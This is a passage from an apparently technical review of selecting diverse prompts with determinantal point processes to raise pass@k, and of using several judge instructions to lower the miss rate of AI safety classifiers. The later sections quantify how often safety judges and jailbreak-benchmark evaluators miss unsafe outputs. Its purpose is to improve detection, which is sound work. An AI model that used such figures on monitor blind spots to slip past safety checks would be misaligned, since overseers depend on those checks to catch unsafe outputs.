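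The comparisons also don't show how much of the gain comes from the coverage loss, because none of them keeps the same DPP and drops only that loss. MMR, a simpler rule that subtracts a similarity penalty from each model's predicted quality, solved 84.2% with ten models from the smaller pool, but it measured similarity with a separate, fixed set of vectors.

The training draws can be far larger than the sets FlexRouter selects. Because the vectors have 128 entries, an unrestricted draw can contain up to 128 models. If all 5,000 qualities were 0.5 and the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the average draw would contain about 116. Such a draw would nearly always include a correct model, so the kernel would learn little from the loss about sets of ten. The k-DPP form would remove this mismatch in size.

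FlexRouter can also stop adding models when the next one would multiply the determinant by less than τ times the first model's factor. With τ = 0.2, it used an average of 6.4 models per question instead of ten, and the share of questions solved on the larger pool's training tasks fell from 98.9% to 97.7%. A prompt selector could similarly generate fewer answers for easy questions.

### From models to prompts

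The coverage loss could be applied unchanged to a table of prompts and questions. The main change would be in how the vectors are computed. FlexRouter learns each model's vector from that model's successes and failures, so it can't use a new model until the model has a record. For prompts, a small network could compute each vector from the prompt's text, which would let the selector handle new prompts. If the network also took the question as input, the similarities between prompts could change with the question.

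Nobody appears to have tested this on instruction prompts. RouterEval's models come from many developers and differ widely in skill. Prompts for one model are likely to overlap more in which questions they get right, so there may be much less complementarity to learn. Training would also require many labels. When Wei and colleagues trained on a quarter of the questions, FlexRouter's average for the smaller pool fell only from 88.4% to 86.0%, but that is still roughly 1,650 questions, each with a result for every model. Labelling that many questions for 200 prompts would take about 330,000 answers, compared with the 4,000 that DIPPER used for each task.

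### CEIL

*Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* describes an earlier system, CEIL, which trained a DPP on how well a language model performed. CEIL chooses worked examples for a single prompt. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (2022) had already used a DPP for this task, with a fixed kernel built from a retriever's relevance scores and the structures that examples share. CEIL replaced that kernel's fixed vectors with two trainable encoders, one for the new question and one for the examples.

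CEIL also had no observed best set to learn from, so it learned from comparisons between sets. For each training question, it retrieved 100 relevant examples, drew 50 random sets of 16 from them, and scored each set by the probability that the language model gave to the correct answer when prompted with it. The loss penalises the kernel when a worse set gets a higher DPP probability than a better one, or when the gap is too small. The two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when they are compared, so training never has to compute it.

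CEIL averaged 56.8% over 12 datasets, compared with 53.4% for EPR, a retriever trained to score examples one at a time. An untrained DPP on ordinary BERT embeddings averaged 45.4%, slightly below the 45.7% from taking the most relevant examples by the same embeddings. Diversity helped only after training, and even then most of the gain came from the trained vectors. On the six datasets used to compare selection rules, EPR averaged 56.7%. Taking the most relevant examples by CEIL's trained vectors raised the average to 60.3%, and greedy DPP selection added only another 0.4 points.

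Choosing in-context examples differs from choosing instruction prompts because the language model reads all the examples together and gives one answer. Examples can help or interfere with one another, so each set needs its own run of the model, up to 2.2 million sets for a dataset with 44,000 training questions. Separate prompts don't interact, so every possible set can be scored by arithmetic from one success table. CEIL also maximises the quality of one answer rather than the chance that at least one of several is correct, so its gains are not evidence about pass@k.

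CEIL's results also depended on its starting weights. On MTOP, a dataset of commands to a digital assistant, training from ordinary BERT gave 41.3%, worse than the 52.1% from retrieval with untrained BERT. Starting from EPR's weights gave 67.4%. The coverage loss may also be sensitive to its starting point, because it isn't convex even when only the quality weights are trainable. A sensible precaution would be to learn to predict each prompt's success before training on sets. FlexRouter's auxiliary loss does something similar, and Wei and colleagues say it stabilises training.

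### Overfitting and questions without a signal

Giving each of 200 prompts a vector of 128 numbers means fitting 25,600 parameters. Twenty development questions supply only 4,000 labels, so the kernel could easily overfit.

Learning fewer parameters would help. In *k-DPPs*, Kulesza and Taskar (2011) kept 55 image-similarity kernels fixed and learned only how much weight to give each, using pairs of sets that people had compared for diversity. The same approach suits the coverage loss. If a selector picks one of several kernels at random, with the weights as probabilities, and draws prompts from that kernel's k-DPP, the overall miss probability is the weighted average of the kernels' miss probabilities. The loss −log(1 − P(miss)) is then convex in the weights, so the optimiser can find the best combination. Using one kernel from prompt texts, one from prompt-question embeddings and one from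 activations would require fitting only three weights.

The kernel can't learn from some questions. If every prompt fails, F is the whole pool and P(miss) is 1 for any kernel. The logarithmic loss is then infinite, so training has to leave the question out or limit its loss. Wei and colleagues don't explain how they handle this. Questions that every prompt fails are probably more common with 200 prompts for one model than with thousands of different models. In the k-DPP form, a question also gives no signal if fewer than k prompts fail, since every set then contains a success. For k = 5, the kernel learns only from questions that at least one prompt solves and at least five don't.

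Questions that only one prompt solves have a large influence on training. Suppose the current kernel treats 200 prompts as equally good and unrelated. If only one of them solves a question, a set of five prompts misses it with probability 97.5%. A small reduction in that probability lowers the loss about 39 times as much as the same reduction on a question that half the prompts solve. This extra weight is useful if the success is real, but it may be a lucky guess. Rerunning the successful prompt on that question would take little compute and catch many lucky guesses. Minimising P(miss) without the logarithm would remove the extra weight.

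### New tasks and new models

A trained kernel can perform much worse than untrained retrieval on a task unlike its training data. After training on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, CEIL scored 47.3 points below untrained BERT retrieval on MTOP. Training on MTOP and testing on MNLI gave a gain of 3.9 points.

FlexRouter beat the best baseline on new tasks, but the evidence from the smaller pool is weak. There, it led by five questions out of 541 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and by two out of 756 on MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. Its MuSR score was 77.4% in the main results and 83.8% in another run, a difference far larger than its lead. On the larger pool's two new tasks, it led by 2.7 and 1.8 points.

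The success table also becomes outdated when the language model changes. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* remeasures the accuracy of its seven prompts for every model it tests. A learned kernel may transfer somewhat better. CEIL's selector, trained with the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, still beat BERT retrieval when it chose examples for the much larger Codex. A kernel that uses the answering model's activations is less likely to transfer, because another model's activations can differ in length and meaning.

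Testing an old kernel on a new model takes much less work than retraining it. Running the kernel's five prompts and the five top-scoring prompts on 100 new questions requires at most 1,000 answers from the new model. If the kernel's set no longer solves more questions than the top-scoring set, the top-scoring set is the safer choice until there is a new table.

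## Results on reasoning tasks

No published study appears to have drawn instruction prompts from a DPP and measured pass@k. The closest evidence comes from DIPPER, which picks prompts greedily with a DPP's kernel but mostly measures accuracy after a vote, and from studies that measure pass@k but vary the prompts without a DPP. Results are mixed for DPPs that select models or responses instead of prompts. FlexRouter's sets of ten language models solved more questions than sets chosen by competing methods. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* reports that PoolDPP, which selects finished responses, had a slightly lower pass@10 on GSM8K than ordinary sampling.

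### DIPPER with majority voting

Hu and colleagues tested DIPPER mainly on 500 questions from MATH, using 20 to score the prompts and 480 for the final test. In most experiments, Qwen2-MATH-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, answered the questions at a temperature of 0.7. Each prompt in a set produced one answer, and the most common answer was used as the final one.

Their first experiment used all seven sample instructions that they later gave to GPT-4o, without selecting among them. When the model answered seven times without any of these instructions, the vote was right on 55.76% of questions. Using a single instruction for all seven answers gave an average accuracy of 56.55% across the seven instructions, and using each instruction once gave 57.31%. About half of the total gain of 1.55 points therefore came from having an instruction, and the other half from mixing them.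 Hu and colleagues give no figure for repeating the best of the seven, which is the comparison that matters to someone who has development questions. Mixing also did little to vary the final answers. Seven attempts produced about three different answers on average, whether they used one instruction or all seven.

The full system selects k prompts from the pool of 200. With k = 9, its accuracy was almost ten points higher than that of a single answer, and with k = 3 it slightly beat a single answer from the larger Qwen2-MATH-7B. Hu and colleagues describe the ten-point increase as a gain of about 20%, so a single answer must have scored around 50%. Voting over seven repeated answers reached 55.76%, so voting alone probably accounts for roughly half of the increase.

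The best test of the determinant is the comparison with top-scoring selection, because both methods use the same pool and development scores. Hu and colleagues give exact figures on MATH for two newer models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each cell lists the smaller model's accuracy first. Random+, DIPPER's sampling variant, ignores similarity.

| Method | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
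| Repeated sampling | 42.2 / 47.4 | 44.3 / 49.5 | 45.1 / 51.1 | 45.4 / 51.7 |
| Random+ | 42.2 / 50.3 | 45.0 / 51.9 | 46.3 / 52.9 | 47.0 / 53.5 |
| Top-scoring selection | 43.0 / 51.4 | 44.7 / 53.3 | 45.9 / 53.0 | 47.8 / 53.0 |
| DIPPER | 43.0 / 51.6 | 44.9 / 52.6 | 46.5 / 53.3 | 49.3 / 54.5 |

Averaged over the eight settings, DIPPER gained 2.4 points over repeated sampling. Choosing the top-scoring prompts gained 1.9, so the determinant added a little under half a point. Each test question is worth 0.2 points, so DIPPER's sets solved between three fewer and seven more questions than the top-scoring sets, depending on the setting. If two sets gave different results on 50 questions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about seven questions.

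For Qwen3-1.7B, top-scoring selection stopped improving after five prompts, while DIPPER kept improving up to nine. This is expected if larger top-scoring sets contain more near-copies. The experiments did not include a simpler diversity rule, such as maximising the average distance between prompts, so they don't show that the determinant is the best way to avoid near-copies. Hu and colleagues don't state which value of α, the weight on accuracy, produced their main results.

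DIPPER also did better than repeated sampling in tests with Llama-3.2-3B and in tests on GSM8K and the science and technology questions of MMLU-STEM. The gains on GSM8K were small because the model already answered most of those questions correctly.

Results were less consistent on three word tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, where Llama-3.1-8B used instructions that another model had inferred from five worked examples. In word sorting, DIPPER scored 38.8% with three prompts, below the 42.1% from repeated sampling, but with nine prompts it scored 50.0%, above repeated sampling's 46.0%. Using the nine top-scoring prompts gave only 33.8%. On the synonyms task, DIPPER scored 18.75% with nine prompts, and top-scoring selection scored 17.5%. These two methods' scores on that task are all multiples of 1.25, which suggests that the test had 80 questions and that DIPPER answered one more correctly.

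Hu and colleagues also tested how the choice of pool affects results. They grouped the 200 prompts into four clusters by meaning and drew random sets of five from a single cluster or from the whole pool. Sets from the single cluster had a much smaller semantic volume and much lower accuracy. This supports using a varied pool, although the prompts in that cluster may also have been individually worse.

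In another experiment, the model reviewed its own five answers before the vote, and accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. This shows that DIPPER works alongside self-review, but there was no matching test with repeated sampling, so it is unclear whether diverse prompts make the review more useful.

### Votes and pass@k

Pass@k can't be lower than accuracy after voting, but one set of prompts may do better than another in a vote and still have a lower pass@k. Suppose 80% of questions are counting puzzles and 20% are age puzzles, and a correct answer needs two of three votes to win. The success rates for prompts A, B and C are the same as before.

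| Set | Correct after voting | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| A three times | 82% | 93% |
| A, B and C once each | 75% | 97% |

C is usually wrong on counting puzzles, so most votes on those puzzles are correct only if A and B are both right. C's correct answers on age puzzles still raise pass@3, however. DIPPER's gains after voting therefore can't be converted into gains in pass@k.

One of DIPPER's experiments comes closer to measuring pass@k. Hu and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter reward model score each answer from Llama-3B and kept the highest-scoring one, instead of counting votes. This is best-of-N selection, where N is the number of answers. With a perfect reward model, its accuracy would equal pass@k. All the methods that used DIPPER's pool clearly beat repeated sampling. Selection by volume was still the best of them, but its lead was smaller than with voting.

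The determinant's lead shrank in this experiment. It should have grown if the determinant worked mainly by adding rare correct answers that a vote would miss. This suggests that top-scoring and volume-based sets had similar pass@k, but the evidence is weak because the reward model's mistakes could hide a difference. Scoring an answer with the reward model also takes about as much arithmetic as generating more than 20 answers of the same length with the 3-billion-parameter model.

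### Random instructions and question-specific ideas

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, measured the chance of getting at least one correct answer in up to 100 attempts per question. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions they report EM@100 (exact match), the share of questions for which at least one of 100 answers exactly matches the correct one. For programming they report Pass@100, which counts a program as correct if it passes all the hidden tests.

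Their simplest method draws a short text at random before each attempt and adds it to the prompt. It uses no DPP and no quality or similarity scores. They compared lists of three kinds of text. A role describes a personality, such as an innovator or a perfectionist. An instruction describes a way of working, such as writing the tests before the program. As a control, they used lines from "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The programming lists had 13 roles and ten instructions, so each instruction came up about ten times in 100 attempts.

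On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4o-mini had a Pass@100 of 82.1% with no added text, 82.6% with roles, 81.6% with "Jabberwocky" and 89.9% with instructions. Changing the text alone did not help, and changing the personality barely helped. The instructions also produced the least similar programs, with an average word-based similarity of 0.16, compared with about 0.21 for the other three conditions.

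Wang and colleagues obtained larger gains on some benchmarks by adding ideas written for each question. Either the answering model or a second model reads the question and proposes ways to solve it, and each attempt receives one of these ideas. The best results came from using ideas from four models. The table shows the largest relative gain for each type of task, all with GPT-4o-mini. The 80% figure for MATH is calculated from the reported relative gain.

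| Benchmark | Added text | Without | With | Relative gain | Extra questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | ideas from four models | 78.5% | 87.0% | 10.8% | 17 of 200 |
| MATH | random instructions | 73% | 80% | 9.6% | 7 of 100 |
| MBPP | random instructions | 82.1% | 89.9% | 9.5% | about 31 of 399 |

The MBPP result is the most convincing of the three because the test set is larger and the programs have to pass hidden tests. Guessing is again a problem on MMLU-Pro, where 100 random choices among ten options would almost always include the correct one. GPT-4o-mini reaches only 78.5% because it keeps choosing the same few options, so anything that makes it guess more widely raises EM@100, even if its reasoning is no better. The gain also depends partly on help from other models. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own ideas, EM@100 was 83.5%.

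None of these comparisons includes the best single instruction used 100 times, so some of the gain could come from having a useful instruction at all rather than from having diverse ones. An experiment by Wang and colleagues on the programming benchmark HumanEval separates these explanations more clearly. They gave GPT-4o-mini 1, 50 or 100 different ideas per problem. Pass@k was noticeably lower with one idea, so having several did help, although with only one idea, a bad one spoils every attempt at that problem.

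Relevance mattered too. Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of added text. Results were best with ideas about how to solve the question. Baking tips and word-for-word copies of the question did not help and sometimes made results worse. Loosely related study advice and paraphrases of the question came in between. This is another reason to leave irrelevant prompts out of a DPP's candidate pool.

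Stronger models gained less. On HumanEval, with ideas from the answering model, Qwen2.5-7B solved eight more of the 164 problems, Qwen2.5-32B solved two more and Qwen2.5-72B solved no more. With ideas from four models, the gains were nine, five and three. Qwen2.5-72B had only six unsolved problems to begin with, so it solved half of them.

When Wang and colleagues chose the answers on MATH by majority vote instead, none of the added texts gave a consistent improvement. Hu and colleagues did find gains after voting on the same benchmark, but they used smaller answering models and only prompts that had passed an accuracy test. Wang and colleagues drew their prompts without such a test. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

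### Why random mixing lowers the failure rate

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, drawing a new prompt for each attempt lowers the failure rate. The main idea can be shown with one question, where f is the probability that a given prompt fails on it. If one prompt is drawn and used k times, the chance that every attempt fails is E[f^k], where E is now the average over prompts. If a new prompt is drawn each time, the chance is (E[f])^k, which is never larger than E[f^k] because x^k is convex.

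If the pool contains only A and C, and counting and age puzzles are equally common, choosing one prompt at random and using it twice fails on 29.5% of questions. Drawing again before the second attempt lowers this to 20.25%, and using each prompt once lowers it to 11%. Each step is a drop of 9.25 points, a quarter of the squared difference between the two prompts' failures. The theorem covers only the first step. Top-scoring selection, greedy selection and a k-DPP also take the second step, because they never use a prompt twice.

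The comparison so far is with a prompt chosen at random, but a user would normally repeat a prompt they already trust. The theorem therefore has to limit how much worse the other prompts can be. Its fidelity assumption states that, for every k, repeating any prompt from the pool k times fails at most 1 + ε times as often as repeating the usual prompt k times, with ε below 1. The dispersion assumption states that the prompts must differ on every question that at least one of them can solve. More exactly, the logarithm of the failure probability must deviate from its mean by at least μ on average. Then

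P_mixed(k) ≤ (P_usual(k) − P_usual(∞)) / (1 + C_k) + P_mixed(∞),

where P(k) is the probability that k attempts all fail, and P(∞) is the share of questions that remain unsolved however many attempts there are. For large k, C_k grows at least in proportion to μ²k / (1 + ε). Prompts that differ more make the failure rate fall faster, while prompts that do worse than the usual one slow it down. P_mixed(∞) can't exceed P_usual(∞), because a question counts as permanently unsolved only if every prompt always fails on it.

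Wang and colleagues treat the fidelity assumption as a guideline for choosing prompts rather than a fact about them, but it excludes some of the most useful combinations. Suppose A is the usual prompt. After ten attempts, A alone fails on 1.4% of questions and C alone on 5.4%, almost four times as many, so the assumption doesn't hold for any ε below 1. Yet choosing A or C at random for each of the ten attempts fails on only 0.03%.

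The theorem also gives no useful figure for a small budget. In the proof, C_k equals (C₁k − C₂√k − ε) / (1 + ε), where C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants. When k is small, C_k can be negative, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. The theorem also doesn't account for similarity between prompts, so it supports using several good prompts, but not choosing them with a DPP rather than at random.

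### Stronger baselines

Comparisons with repeated sampling can overstate the benefit of varying prompts if the sampling temperature is too low. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for the gains in the table above. On HumanEval, they also tried temperatures from 0 to 1.4 and compared the best Pass@100 of each method. Random instructions still beat repeated sampling, but by only 2.6%, or about four problems.

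Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, reproduced GuidedSampling, a method in which one model suggests concepts for a problem and another uses them to answer. The original comparison with repeated sampling had used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together account for half the probability. Labiad and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.0 and top-p to 0.95 for both methods, and tested 25 combinations of Qwen2.5 models on 500 MATH questions. With these settings, GuidedSampling had a lower pass@50 than repeated sampling in 24 of the 25 combinations, by up to 2.2 points.

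This was partly because the Qwen2.5 models suggested only one or two concepts per problem. But Llama-3.2-3B suggested about three, and its pass@50 also fell, from 88.1% to 86.7%. Repeated sampling with the Qwen2.5 models already solved between 89% and 96% of the questions, which left little room for improvement.

DIPPER's experiments used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. These settings are less restrictive than the original GuidedSampling settings but more restrictive than the revised ones. Hu and colleagues do not report results at other settings. A higher temperature might not have helped much with voting, since it also produces more wrong answers, but a test of pass@k would need to include it. The lack of other settings matters less for the comparison between DIPPER and top-scoring selection, because both used the same temperature and top-p.

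### Writing directions for each question

The pool can be generated as needed instead of in advance. Labiad and colleagues changed GuidedSampling so that the model lists up to ten different concepts for each problem in one pass. For a probability puzzle about drawing beads from a bag, the list included drawing a tree of outcomes and treating the draws as a Markov chain. Because the model writes each concept after the earlier ones, it can avoid repeating itself, roughly as a DPP does when it selects from a finished pool.

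The test used MATH problems that the answering model had failed 100 times in a row. With Qwen2.5-32B as the answering model, a fresh round of repeated sampling had a pass@50 of 11.8%. Concepts from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised it by 8.8 points. Across all combinations of models, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 9.7. Only 178 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set met the criterion for Qwen2.5-32B, so the 8.8-point gain corresponds to about 16 problems.

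Labiad and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write better concepts, while leaving the answering model unchanged. For each list of concepts, the answering model made a fixed number of attempts, divided as evenly as possible among them, and a judge model graded the attempts. One reward was 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Pass@k also counts whether at least one attempt succeeds, and the coverage loss for a DPP is designed to make this more likely. Another reward was the success rate of the best concept in the list. Both rewards applied to the whole list, so a concept that failed on its own could still be part of a successful list.

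On 1,000 new problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed 128 times, training raised pass@128 to 39.2%, compared with 19.0% for repeated sampling. The trained model's concepts also worked better than those of an untrained model with 32 billion parameters, and they helped Llama-3.3-70B, which was not involved in the training. The gain in pass@128 is the largest pass@k gain among these studies, but it applies only to problems chosen because repeated sampling had failed on them. The gain also isn't purely a result of diversity, because training can lead the model to include part of the solution in a concept, which would help even if all ten concepts were similar.

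### Costs outside the sampling budget

These studies usually compare methods at the same number of answers per question, which doesn't count the work of writing the prompts and choosing among them.

| Method | Other selection rules on the same pool | Work done once | Extra work per question | Included in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER (Hu and colleagues) | top-scoring and random | 200 prompts, 4,000 development answers | none | no |
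| Random instructions (Wang and colleagues) | none | a short list of instructions | none | no, but very small |
| Question-specific ideas (Wang and colleagues) | none | none | up to 100 ideas | only in separate tests of token use |
| Trained concepts (Labiad and colleagues) | none | training the concept model | up to ten concepts | no |

DIPPER generated 4,000 development answers, or about eight for each of the 480 test questions, so a set of nine prompts used about 17 answers per question in total. The extra answers probably don't explain its lead after voting. For the two Qwen3 models, going from seven repeated answers to nine added only 0.3 and 0.6 points, and eight more would be unlikely to close gaps of 3.8 and 2.8 points. The extra answers could matter a lot for pass@k. If each attempt solves a question with probability 0.1, nine attempts succeed at least once 61% of the time and 17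 attempts 83% of the time. Spread over 100,000 questions, the development answers would add only 0.04 per question. Top-scoring selection needs the same development answers, so counting them wouldn't change its comparison with DIPPER.

In a separate test on HumanEval with 50 attempts per problem, Wang and colleagues counted the tokens used to write ideas. Using question-specific ideas still solved more problems than repeated sampling for the same total number of output tokens. Asking for 10 or 50 ideas at once was more efficient than asking for one at a time. Using random instructions also solved more problems than repeated sampling, with about the same number of output tokens.

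Wang and colleagues also compared question-specific ideas with DIPPER on 100 MATH problems, using GPT-4o-mini and 50 attempts per problem. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, so this is the closest thing to a published pass@k result for prompts selected by volume. The question-specific ideas solved more problems with fewer output tokens. However, the test didn't compare DIPPER with top-scoring or random sets from its own pool, so it can't show whether using the determinant to select prompts helped. The token comparison also depends on the number of test problems. If DIPPER's 4,000 development answers were counted, they would add 40 answers per problem to the original 50.

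The trained concept model requires by far the most compute up front. To find suitable training problems, Labiad and colleagues ran the answering model 128 times on each candidate from DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 problems. If they tested the whole set, this step alone took about 13 million answers. Once trained, the concept model adds little compute per question, because it has 7 billion parameters and writes a short list, while a much larger model writes 128 full solutions. Someone with a few thousand questions could never save enough compute to make up for the initial work, but a company that already had the trained model could use it with several answering models.

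## Results on missed unsafe outputs

No published study appears to have drawn instruction prompts from a DPP and measured their miss rate. This applies both to prompts that elicit a model's answers in an audit and to prompts that tell a safety judge how to classify those answers. PoolDPP (from *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*) and the sampler in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* aim to diversify a model's responses rather than the instructions. Less direct evidence comes from studies that give a judge several instructions without using a DPP to choose them, and from studies that repeat or rank the requests in an audit.

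### What a second judge instruction adds

Suppose two judge instructions each catch 80% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. A safety team runs both and reviews every output that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both instructions miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of unsafe outputs. If they always make the same errors, the second instruction doesn't help and the miss rate stays at 20%. Independent errors also raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

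Among 10,000 outputs of which 100 are unsafe, one instruction catches 80 and raises 495 false alarms. Two independent instructions catch 96 and raise about 965 false alarms. The team has to review about 470 more safe outputs to find 16 more unsafe ones.

Part of this gain does not depend on the second instruction. If the judge scores each output, the team can catch more unsafe outputs with one instruction by lowering the threshold for flagging. How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of safe and unsafe outputs follow two normal distributions (bell curves) of the same width, the options compare as follows.

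| Judge | False-alarm rate | Unsafe outputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction | 5% | 80 | 495 |
| One instruction, lower threshold | 9.75% | 88 | 965 |
| Either of two, independent errors | 9.75% | 96 | 965 |
| Either of two, independent errors, higher thresholds | 5% | 91 | 495 |

At the same false-alarm rate, the second instruction catches 8 or 11 more unsafe outputs, not 16. A fair comparison has to fix the false-alarm rate before looking at the miss rate, because otherwise the set that flags the most outputs would win.

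False alarms also complicate the choice of a diverse pair. The two prompts in an ideal pair miss different unsafe outputs but wrongly flag the same safe ones. With the rates above, such a pair would have a miss rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the worst pair, the prompts miss the same unsafe outputs and wrongly flag different safe ones, which would give a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

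Counting how often two instructions disagree barely distinguishes these cases. In the independent example, the two instructions disagree on about 32 unsafe outputs and 940 safe ones, so 97% of the disagreements are on safe outputs. A kernel built from verdicts on ordinary outputs would therefore mostly favour pairs that raise different false alarms. The similarities should instead be calculated from outputs that people have labelled unsafe. The false-alarm rate could be accounted for separately, for example by lowering the quality score of instructions that flag too many safe outputs.

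Real judges can make more errors than the two in this example. Broadwater and Broadwater used GPT-4o-mini as their judge. In a check of 200 answers, it missed 24% of those that the human reviewer scored as unsafe. The paper's reported rates imply that it also flagged about 16% of the others.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a test of how models respond to requests written to get around their safeguards. An ensemble of evaluators judges the responses. It called 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance of any ensemble the developers tried. They had tuned it to keep misses low, accepting more false alarms. At these rates, if 100 of 10,000 outputs were unsafe, the ensemble would catch about 84 of them and wrongly flag about 3,750 safe ones. Ordinary outputs are probably easier to judge, since even trained human annotators find the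 responses in this benchmark difficult. But this ensemble would still flag about 38% of the responses from a model that never gave a hazardous one, so the benchmark grades models against a fixed reference under the same evaluation settings.

### Fifteen wordings of one safety question

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested whether several wordings of a judge's instruction work better than one. Seven vision-language models, which read images as well as text, each classified every input under 15 instructions. All the instructions asked the model to begin with U for unsafe or S for safe, but they differed in wording and in what the model could write after the letter. The unsafe score is the model's probability of writing U rather than S. Rewording the instruction often changed this score a lot. The standard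 deviation across the 15 scores for one input averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark.

Weng and colleagues compared the average of the 15 scores with the score from each of two single instructions, both chosen using labelled training images from the benchmark UnsafeBench. One caught the most unsafe images at a given false-alarm rate, and the other gave the scores that were most accurate as probabilities. They set every threshold to give at most 5% false alarms on the training images, then tested on new UnsafeBench images and on HoliSafe-Bench, a separate benchmark that pairs images with text queries. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of unsafe inputs caught and the second is the percentage of safe inputs wrongly flagged, averaged over the seven models.

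| Score | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 instructions | 29.7 / 6.0 | 40.7 / 17.4 |
| One instruction, chosen for detection | 30.7 / 5.9 | 35.6 / 16.2 |
| One instruction, chosen for accurate probabilities | 17.2 / 5.4 | 28.9 / 17.4 |

On UnsafeBench, the single instruction chosen for detection caught one percentage point more of the unsafe images than averaging all 15 instructions did, with a fifteenth of the model calls. It also caught more when Weng and colleagues set the false-alarm rates exactly equal, at 1%, 5% and 10%. The selection criterion mattered much more than the number of instructions. The instruction with the most accurate probabilities caught only 17.2% of unsafe images, and for two models it tended to rate safe images as more unsafe than the unsafe ones. A DPP for judge instructions should therefore define quality as detection at a false-alarm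 rate that the team can accept.

The ranking of the scores changed on HoliSafe-Bench. Thresholds meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave 16% to 17%, and the rate was not the same for all three scores. When Weng and colleagues used HoliSafe-Bench's own labels to equalise the rates, the average caught more unsafe outputs than the single instruction at false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, but fewer at 1%. Averaging seems to work better on unfamiliar data, except when the team can tolerate very few false alarms.

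The experiments by Weng and colleagues show how many errors the 15 instructions share. For each model and benchmark, they sorted the inputs by how much their scores varied across the instructions. In seven of the 14 combinations, all 15 instructions gave the same verdict on almost every input in the least variable tenth, yet between 15% and 30% of those verdicts were wrong. These errors include both misses and false alarms, and no selection from the 15 could correct them. A pool with little variety limits every selection method in this way. The experiments did not select a diverse subset of the instructions or test a rule that flags an input whenever any one instruction does.

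The results also suggest that similarity in meaning may be a poor measure for choosing diverse prompts. The 15 instructions fall into three groups according to what the model may write after the letter. Differences in wording within a group accounted for 87% of the variance in scores. A DPP that uses text embeddings could treat many of these paraphrases as near-copies, although the models respond to them quite differently. The variance doesn't prove that the paraphrases catch different unsafe inputs, since scores can vary a lot without crossing the threshold, or mainly on safe inputs.

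### Twelve ways to check a proof

Results from checking mathematical proofs are more encouraging for varied prompts. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that together would catch all 140 flawed proofs among 200 model-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each flawed proof, using a correct proof and a grading guide. Claude Code, a coding agent, then repeatedly revised a set of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B so that, for each flawed proof, at least one prompt would lead the model to the right error. Rejecting a proof for the wrong reason did not count.

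The search therefore minimised a miss rate directly. The final 12 prompts together missed three of the 140 errors, or about 2%, while the strictest prompt alone missed 32, or 23%. The prompts differ in method as well as strictness. One has the model check whether each step follows from earlier ones, and another has it look for counterexamples to the proof's lemmas. A third has it identify any repairs the proof would need, and reject the proof if there are any. Some pairs gave very different verdicts, and one pair disagreed on 51% of the problems.

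The 2% figure is probably too optimistic, because the search and the score used the same 140 proofs. The same 12 prompts also worked less well with Qwen3.5-35B, which found errors in only 90 of the flawed proofs. Some of the prompts were far too strict to use alone, with false-alarm rates of up to 37.3% on correct proofs. Rejecting a proof whenever the model reported an error under any of the 12 prompts would give a false-alarm rate at least that high.

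Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed proofs rejected and the share of correct proofs accepted. The resulting ensemble makes 12 calls to the model and accepts a proof if at least eight of them accept it. For Qwen3.5-35B on the ProofBench dataset, balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% with the best of three standard prompts to 85.2% with the ensemble, which had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

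Flagging an output only when several judge instructions object to it can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose three independent instructions each catch 80% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, the rates used earlier. Flagging an output when at least two object would catch 90% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 0.7% of safe ones. Real instructions make some of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller.

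The ensemble has only eight distinct prompts, because it runs a general grading prompt five times. A DPP could not have selected this ensemble, since a DPP never picks the same prompt twice. The comparison with the standard prompts also compares 12 calls with one, so some of the improvement could come from repetition rather than from different prompts.

Proof errors are only an analogy for unsafe outputs. A flawed proof usually has a particular step that an expert can identify as wrong, while the safety of an output can depend on a policy, the context and who is asking. In the first search, 70% of the proofs were flawed, so false alarms mattered much less than they would if one output in a hundred were unsafe. Checking a proof also divides into separate tasks, such as looking for missing cases or testing each lemma. Judging harm may not divide as neatly, and different instructions would then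 be more likely to miss the same unsafe outputs.

### Repeating the same request

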